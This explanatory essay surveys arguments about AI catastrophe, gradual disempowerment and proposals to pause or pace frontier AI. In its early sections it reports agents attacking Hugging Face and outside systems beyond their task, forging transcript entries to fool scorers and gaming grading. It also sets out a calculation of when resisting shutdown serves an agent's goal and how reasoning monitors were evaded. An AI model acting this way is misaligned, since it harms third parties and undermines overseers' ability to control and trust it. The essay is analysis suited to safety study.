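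Whether AI will soon speed up its own development is much less settled, and the versions of the argument with the shortest timelines depend on it. In July 2025 Brookings cited evidence that progress in AI had slowed, which is hard to reconcile with what agents did a year later. However, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts of the work were being automated, but people were still involved.

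### Goals that nobody intended

The agents of 2026 understood what people wanted, while critics could reasonably dismiss the agent that ignored the coin as a toy that didn't. In the transcripts, agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, then joined in because the research seemed useful to the group and they were inclined to help their peers. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

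A model can describe the intended behaviour correctly and still do something else. The most careful study of this is the assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic's July post had suggested that the break-ins were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

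To test this, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same evidence, without the preceding history, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this problem *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It calls a second problem *recklessness*, meaning that the models kept trying to solve their task even when this could cause harm.

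The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its environment was real, but this may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

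Both companies' tests were unusual. The developers had told the models to hack something, switched off the usual safeguards, and in some cases set a problem with no legitimate solution. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and has evidence of improvement. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

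This suggests that training can fix some of these faults, which is the strongest reply to the second premise, though only a partial one. Thirty percent is still a lot. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test, so the result may be weak evidence of how they would behave in a real system. Anthropic also could not find a single root cause. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments that test whether cheating comes from the training environment, the reward or the way developers measure success, and whether one model can pass the habit on to another.

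An important limit of all this evidence is that neither investigation shows an AI system with a lasting aim of its own that conflicts with human interests. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise. The OpenAI agents were mostly pursuing a passing score, though training had failed to keep that pursuit within acceptable bounds.

### When avoiding shutdown pays

The standard argument is that an agent with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, because that would get in the way of the goal. It also has reason to seek computing power, money and access to other systems, which would help it achieve the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones.

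A small calculation shows when the answer works. Suppose an agent's goal makes finishing a task worth 100 points, and that it has a 90 percent chance of finishing if it keeps running. Staying on is then worth 90 points. People now try to switch it off. Let *p* be the chance that resisting works, *L* the points that the agent loses if it tries and fails, and *S* the points that it can expect if it allows the shutdown. Resisting serves the goal better when

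*p* × 90 − (1 − *p*) × *L* > *S*

| Situation | *p* | *L* | Value of resisting | *S* | Better for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown ends the task, and a failed attempt costs nothing | 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 | Resist |
| A failed attempt has a cost | 10% | 20 | −9 | 0 | Allow shutdown |
| The same cost, but a more capable agent | 50% | 20 | 35 | 0 | Resist |
| Another agent would finish the task just as well | 50% | 20 | 35 | 90 | Allow shutdown |
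| Work done after an order to stop is worth nothing | 50% | 20 | −10 | 0 | Allow shutdown |

In the first row, the agent loses nothing if it fails, so resisting is worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of success. A penalty of 20 points deters the agent only while its chance of success is below about 18 percent. A deterrent that works on today's models may therefore stop working on more capable ones, even if their goals are the same.

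In the last two rows, the agent has no reason to resist, either because its goal will be met without it or because work done after an order to stop does not count towards the goal. Developers can try to train an agent to have the latter kind of goal, but they then depend on training to instil the goal they intended, which the second premise calls into doubt.

Mueller regards this argument as anthropomorphic because it credits machines with desires and an instinct for self-preservation. But the calculation includes neither, and a chess program likewise protects its queen without being fond of it. His objection has more force against the assumption that an AI system weighs consequences consistently over a long period, as the agent in the table does. Current models are erratic. Anthropic's internal research model, for example, stopped in one run and continued in most of the others.

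The incidents of 2026 support half of the third premise, because agents gathered resources that nobody had given them. Some joined the attack on Hugging Face to obtain infrastructure or credentials that the group could share, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a service it needed to complete its exercise.

They do not support the other half, and some details are evidence against it. Many OpenAI agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own runs, to give the others information. Coordinators looked for agents that had little budget left, or that expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, and pressed them to volunteer. This fits the table, where an agent with almost no chance of finishing its own task gains close to nothing by staying on. At Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise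 and broke into outside systems after it found no way to stop. None of these agents acted as if survival mattered for its own sake. If a future agent resists shutdown, it will more likely be trying to finish a task than to survive for its own sake.

### Noticing too late

The companies' own records strongly support the fourth premise. The Claude Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that included this incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, had a model examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

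OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment for reasons investigators could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day, but OpenAI said they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after that.

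Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to catch such behaviour, but developers can accidentally make it less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which developers mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have overestimated how well the training had worked.

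Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The OpenAI transcripts suggest that this restraint helps. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, and although its agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions, they did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. This is largely why the investigators could establish the agents' motives.

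Reasoning that looks honest can also mislead. Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, and one type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well. Wijk and colleagues faced a related difficulty. They had far more text than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself produced about 5 percent of the activity under investigation.

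Agents had inserted false entries into at least 96 of the transcripts. The entries that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents were nearly always trying to fool the scorer rather than people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives but less so about their abilities, because a person checking the same record would see the same false entries, and the investigators could not rule out better forgeries that they had missed.

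The case against the fourth premise is that people regained control each time. In Anthropic's tests, newer monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Google found that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Mueller adds that superior calculation would not give a machine unlimited power over physical resources or social institutions, which is consistent with the incidents.

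Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI systems will have either the ability or the motive to gain power in the physical world, so they propose protecting the likely targets, for example by keeping power plants off the internet. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they called this *resilience*, meaning defences spread across society instead of a single barrier around the technology. Resilience would help against a runaway agent as much as against a criminal, which makes it attractive to people who disagree about which is more likely. It limits the damage from a failure that people notice late, but does less against an agent that is still improving and can try again elsewhere.

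### The pressure to go ahead

Evidence for the fifth premise comes mostly from people in the industry, including Coxon and the employees who asked for a way to slow development. Anthropic says that safety work must mature faster than capabilities advance, and it supports a coordinated slowdown partly for that reason. A company that could comfortably slow down alone would need coordination less.

All the incidents happened in testing, so they cannot show that competition leads companies to release a system they know to be unsafe. OpenAI's response counts slightly against that premise. The company withdrew the main model involved, and the investigators report that even its own researchers could not use it. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to avoid selling a system that attacks third parties.

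But the incidents show that a model can be dangerous before it is released. Testing a hacking model properly means running it without safeguards, which is standard practice, and a company in a hurry to test may isolate it badly. Slow adoption by customers offers no protection at that stage. Narayanan and Kapoor concede something close to this when they write that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm, and the same is true of an agent that has escaped from a test.

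Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their May essay in reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepts their view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its risks are abnormal because even its developers do not know what a new model will be able to do. In Thompson's view, this justifies extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor identify three features of extraordinary measures: they act on anticipated harm instead of harm that has occurred, restrict people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

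This is a sensible test for rules against misuse, the essay's subject, because a company that sells a general tool is only indirectly connected to the criminal who buys it. The test fits the Hugging Face attack less well. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on OpenAI's computers, so a rule restricting OpenAI would not burden a bystander, and the harm had already happened. The essay predates the attack by two months, but its warning about emergency powers still applies in full.

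### How likely, and why experts disagree

The best-known recent estimate is Evan Hubinger's, which puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, notes a shorter-term forecast from Amodei, who wrote days later that AI could potentially take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This forecast is about what AI could do, not what it probably will do, but people can check it soon.

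Forecasters outside the companies have given much lower numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, put it at 0.38 percent. The machine learning researchers surveyed that year typically said 5 or 10 percent. These answers all predate the break-ins and cover different periods and outcomes. The survey included disasters in which humanity survives but loses power, which the tournament figures exclude.

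Some of the spread in estimates comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose that each of the five premises has the same probability, given that the ones before it are true. Someone who gives each premise 90 percent arrives at 59 percent for the whole argument. At 70 percent each, the result is 17 percent, at 50 percent it is 3 percent, and at 30 percent it is about a quarter of 1 percent. The highest of these results is more than 200 times the lowest, although the probabilities for each premise differ by at most a factor of three. Extinction needs a further step, since people might lose control of AI and survive. Someone who gives each premise 70 percent would have to give that step about 60 percent to reach Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent.

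Such calculations deserve caution. Splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability, regardless of the actual risk, because people rarely assign any one step a probability close to 100 percent. The steps also depend on one another. If companies are racing, they will probably test less carefully and notice fewer problems, so a person who accepts the fifth premise should usually assign a higher probability to the fourth.

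At a deeper level, people disagree about what to compare AI with. Some see it as the latest in a line of general-purpose technologies and are encouraged by the record, because societies have had time to adapt to the earlier ones. Others see it as a new kind of agent, so they find that record of little use, and the incidents look to them like early warnings. The same facts fit both views. For example, the attack on a company by seven hundred agents can be seen as a badly isolated test with impossible questions, or as a small version of what more capable agents would do.

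Others accept that AI is dangerous but rank the dangers differently. Franzen, like most Americans, worries more about people using AI to harm others. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, argues that US intelligence agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats. Those agencies mainly watch hostile states and groups, so their assessments are better evidence about misuse than about a laboratory accident. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, considers extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The industry does spread the story, but people were worrying about extinction from AI decades before the industry existed.

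By September 2026, policy institutes were also addressing the question, and Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* collected responses from scholars across the institution. Some economists look for an answer in market prices instead of asking experts. More direct evidence may come from METR, which has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all of the company's four incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, so METR may be able to determine whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, a question that OpenAI's terms had excluded.

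## Losing influence gradually, through the economy and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and governments serve people largely because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI supplies the same things more cheaply, they will need people less, and much of the pressure to treat people well will fade. Dependence on human labour gives people influence over institutions, as voting and boycotts do, but it is easier to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

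Kulveit and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the loss could be permanent and end in extinction. Andrew Critch, whom they cite, put the chance of extinction by roughly this route at 50 percent, but that is a personal estimate. The weaker claim, that people would lose bargaining power, is better supported.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Firms mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. AI may be able to do those other jobs too. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision would then lose business to a faster rival. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills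 they expect AI to have, which would make people even less competitive.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people live comfortably but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The argument about culture starts from the idea that beliefs and customs depend on people to spread. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. If AI systems also write, select and pass on ideas, harmful ones could spread without that limit. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their accounts entered the training data of later models,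 and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The feedback loop was real but did little harm, and the cultural argument is the most speculative of the three.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. The argument about the state is that AI could provide the revenue, administration and force instead. Amodei similarly worries that a fully automated army of drones would be less likely than trained soldiers to refuse an unlawful order. Better surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they grow, which would weaken the threat of revolt.

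### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for the state to step in, as voters might expect, if the economy stopped serving people, because the economy also influences the state. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Governments that fear falling behind other countries have their own reasons to adopt AI, and people who grow attached to AI companions may oppose limits on them.

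Tobacco also supports the opposite view, since many governments eventually restricted it. But they did so while the industry's critics still had jobs, votes and audiences. According to the paper, AI could weaken all three at about the same time.

It is less clear who would gain the power that most people lost. AI companies have human shareholders, and if these stay in charge, power would be concentrated among them rather than lost to machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen but think competition would also push owners to delegate to AI, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership protects people poorly in times of rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy, for example, was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats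 lost it to other people, so the example doesn't show that owners would lose control to AI.

### What oil states show

The nearest existing case is a *rentier state*, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. It can keep taxes low and buy loyalty with the proceeds. The "resource curse" is the theory that this kind of wealth harms a country, including its politics.

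The evidence is strongest for dictatorships. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. A pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Other minerals don't show the same pattern.

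Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute this. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Andersen and Ross reply that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when many developing countries nationalised their oil industries and their rulers gained control of the money. The sceptical result disappeared when Andersen and Ross allowed for a change after 1980. Ross is a party to this dispute, but a separate team also found an effect from 1980 to 2007 and none from 1947 to 1979.

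This timing suggests that the effect depends on who collects the money. AI profits go first to private companies, so for now the companies may gain more leverage over citizens than the state does. A government that owned the AI systems, or relied on taxes from a few AI companies, would be more like an oil state.

Some studies find that oil stabilises democracies, others find no effect, and a few suggest that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poorer ones. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. But in all seven local studies that Ross reviews, from countries including Brazil, India and the United States, windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10 percent rise in windfall-like payments to municipalities was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found.

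Researchers also disagree about why oil has these effects. The most relevant explanation here is that people who pay taxes watch their government more closely. Cross-country statistical evidence for this is fragile, but Laura Paler tested it directly in a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. A "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor officials more, and a "windfall" treatment did not.

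Research on oil supports the worry that unearned revenue entrenches those in power, but it doesn't show that such revenue turns established democracies into dictatorships. Evidence of the resource curse is weakest in democracies, and many of the countries that will earn most from AI are already democratic. But AI could also pose a greater risk than oil, because oil states still need human police, soldiers and officials, and a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

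### Wages when machines can do all work

The comparison with oil matters only if AI takes over most of the work people do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what would happen to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They treat work as a large number of small tasks and assume that machines can do more of them each year. The tasks complement one another, so extra output from one is of little use unless output from the others rises too.

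Automation then raises wages by making the remaining human tasks a bottleneck, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later.

In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of machinery for every unit of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of work on an automated task. The tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do and *Y* be output, measured so that an economy without machines produces 1. As long as labour is scarcer than machinery,

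1/*Y*⁴ = (1 − *a*)⁵ + *a*⁵/10,000

Labour's share of income is the first term on the right divided by the sum of both. This gives the following results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages substantially until machines can do about 82 percent of tasks. Wages then fall by 85 percent while machines take over only another 9 percent of tasks. Once machines can do ten elevenths of tasks (about 91 percent), labour is no longer scarcer than machinery, and a worker earns only what an equivalent machine would. After years of rising pay, workers would have little warning of the fall.

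After that, the economy grows by adding machines, and wages stay flat. If machinery grew by 18 percent a year, the long-run growth rate in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, labour's share of income would fall from 9 percent to below half a percent within 20 years.

Whether any of this happens depends on how hard the hardest human tasks are. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- Some tasks always remain out of reach, and automation is gradual. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages rise with it.
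- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- A burst of automation is followed by slow progress on a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough machinery to make labour scarce again.

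Nobody knows which case is closest to reality. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, or if firms adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the first case becomes more likely and the argument about lost influence is much weaker.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies wages in the long run. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI can do all work but that computing power is limited at any given time. A person's work is then worth the computing power it saves. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes computing power that could earn $30 elsewhere, the nurse can charge up to $30. In the model, computing power keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

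Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI. If wages fell below that level, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This result is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two use different starting points. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no computing power, and in the table, too, wages begin and end at 1.0. Today's economy is already well past that starting point. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks, and on their figures a collapse would leave wages about 64 percent below their level at that point.

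Wages could recover if AI sped up research, since better technology makes everyone's work more productive. They could do worse if land, energy or minerals ran short, because workers in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for these resources. Full automation might leave workers richer or poorer, but in both models labour's share of income ends up very small.

Labour's share could stay large for years after AI has learned to do everything. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together managed about 10²¹ in 2023. On those figures, eight billion brains had at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the machines.

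### What people could still sell

A common reply to fears about automation is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin explain it in terms of humans and ants. A vastly superior AI might still trade with people, because time it spends on one job can't be spent on another.

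Restrepo agrees that people would keep earning something, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee them a large share of income. When one trading partner is enormous, it makes both of the goods being traded and effectively sets the price. Comparative advantage also doesn't preserve the leverage workers have from being able to strike. Electricians earn a small part of national income today, but a country would soon be in trouble if they all stopped work. They have this leverage because they are hard to replace, and they would lose it if AI could do all essential work.

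People may always pay for things that only other people can supply. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could technically do everything. Restrepo also expects people to keep some work, such as hospitality and live performance, but thinks the cost of automating it would limit its pay.

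Economists disagree about whether customers would refuse to use a machine however cheap it was. Restrepo doubts it, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for a wedding or a football match, where human involvement is much of what people pay for. Korinek and Suh add that it may become hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges prove clearly fairer.

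How much power citizens keep depends partly on which jobs stay human. A country with a million human musicians and no human judges or police officers might have decent wages, but its citizens would have little influence over the state.

### Votes and welfare states

The strongest objection to the argument is that laws and moral beliefs can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners, students and people too ill to work can all vote, and rich democracies spend a great deal on people without jobs. A government that wants to be re-elected has a reason to serve voters whether or not they pay tax.

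Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while giving voters less influence. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry out policy, until neither they nor the voters understood the laws and policies well enough to challenge them. A government that no longer needed citizens' cooperation would also lose less by restricting their rights.

Welfare states are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they support a minority, or people in certain periods of life, and workers provide most of the money. Those workers have reason to defend the system because they have parents, children and their own old age to think of. No country has tested what happens when almost nobody's work is needed, so nobody has seen a mature democracy fail for this reason either. How much influence citizens have to lose also depends on how far governments heed them now.

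### Fed but without power

Income support would help prevent absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs. It would do much less to prevent relative disempowerment, and could make it worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if most people lived on state payments, they would lose their economic influence over the government and the government would gain influence over them. The richest oil monarchies already provide well for their citizens but give them little say in how they are governed.

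This is a reason to care about how people receive the money, but not to withhold it, since hungry people have even less power. A payment that ministers can cut every year gives them power over those who depend on it. Restrepo mentions the alternative of treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Ownership rights that a government could not easily revoke would give people more security, though a parliament could still change the law. Amodei supports long-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently, but considers people's need for meaning, purpose and agency more important in the end.

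Other protections would have to apply to the state. Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and giving anyone who faces legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They also suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, so that people can see how much influence they are losing.

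In Korinek and Suh's model, a government that slows automation to keep wages growing loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of what full automation would have produced. As that loss grows, companies and rival countries have more reason to evade the rules, which is why Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. If they are right about where people's influence comes from, citizens are in the best position to demand lasting protections while employers and governments still need their work.

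## Slowing, pausing or banning the most advanced AI

Proposals to slow AI development aim to provide time to build lasting protections, which takes years. The labels "pacing", "pause" and "ban" can mislead, so it helps to check what triggers each proposed restriction, what ends it and who enforces it.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would be a pause, since it would end once these conditions were met, and it would not affect existing products. The statement did not specify who would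 enforce the prohibition or judge whether the conditions had been met. Experts disagree so widely about the risk that a scientific consensus could take decades, and until then the pause would work like a ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, has no such conditions. According to their official summary, it would ban developing or deploying any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

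The first definition sets a much lower bar than the usual one, which requires a system to outperform the best humans. The summary does not specify which humans are the comparison. If they are typical people, the frontier models of 2026 arguably qualify already, since they write code, translate and answer medical questions at least as well as most people. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors presumably intend something narrower than their wording.

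A separate part of the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many, so the pause would cover new models far less advanced than the leading models of 2026. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

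The president would largely control how long this pause lasted. A president who wanted to prolong it could leave posts in the department empty, and one who disliked the law could shorten it by filling those posts quickly and approving weak rules.

The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The capacity to deceive is a poor criterion, because a model that can write a convincing novel can probably also lie convincingly. A rule based on a model's tendencies would be easier to defend than one based on its capabilities.

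Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could be forcibly dissolved, a "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on milder rules. But some current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team and a Google DeepMind software engineer who was speaking only for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more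 measured approach".

### Controlling the speed of development

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from company staff, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down. It argues that these tools are needed because companies may soon automate AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

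The letter leaves open when to use the tools, when to stop and who would decide. This vagueness probably helped it attract 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People who want an immediate halt could sign it, as could people who want a way to halt in an emergency but hope it is never used. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

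Amodei made a more specific proposal in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models increasingly help to build their successors (*recursive self-improvement*). The second is that the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could do catastrophic damage.

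He says he had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argues, are a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong. This is a good reason to slow down now rather than earlier, but also a reason to doubt very long pauses, because researchers who study only today's models might miss problems that appear only in stronger ones.

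The September plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
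3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns this into principles for legislation. It adds a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities, during which the company could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei also says that the government should be able to block the training, internal use or sale of models that pose an unacceptable risk, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

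Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei still rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nothing further; it would apply from the start | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |
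| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei's waiting period | A new model with significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides | A government agency |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Passage of the law, for training with 10²⁵ operations or more | A fully staffed department with clear rules | The new department and the courts |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | A system that meets either definition of superintelligence | Nothing | The new department and the courts |

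### How much time a waiting period buys

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The wait he proposed in November would probably gain much less time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

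Every new generation of models has to wait, so the delay is longer than a single wait, but it is shorter than the sum of the waits because research continues during each one with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock found.

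Their two results also suggest how long a wait Amodei's own target would require. As the wait increases from 14 to 60 days, each extra day adds about two days of delay. If the pattern continued, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and a two-year delay about a year. Amodei's proposal would allow a regulator to impose waits that long, but they would be much longer than the 60 to 90 days he suggests as a starting point.

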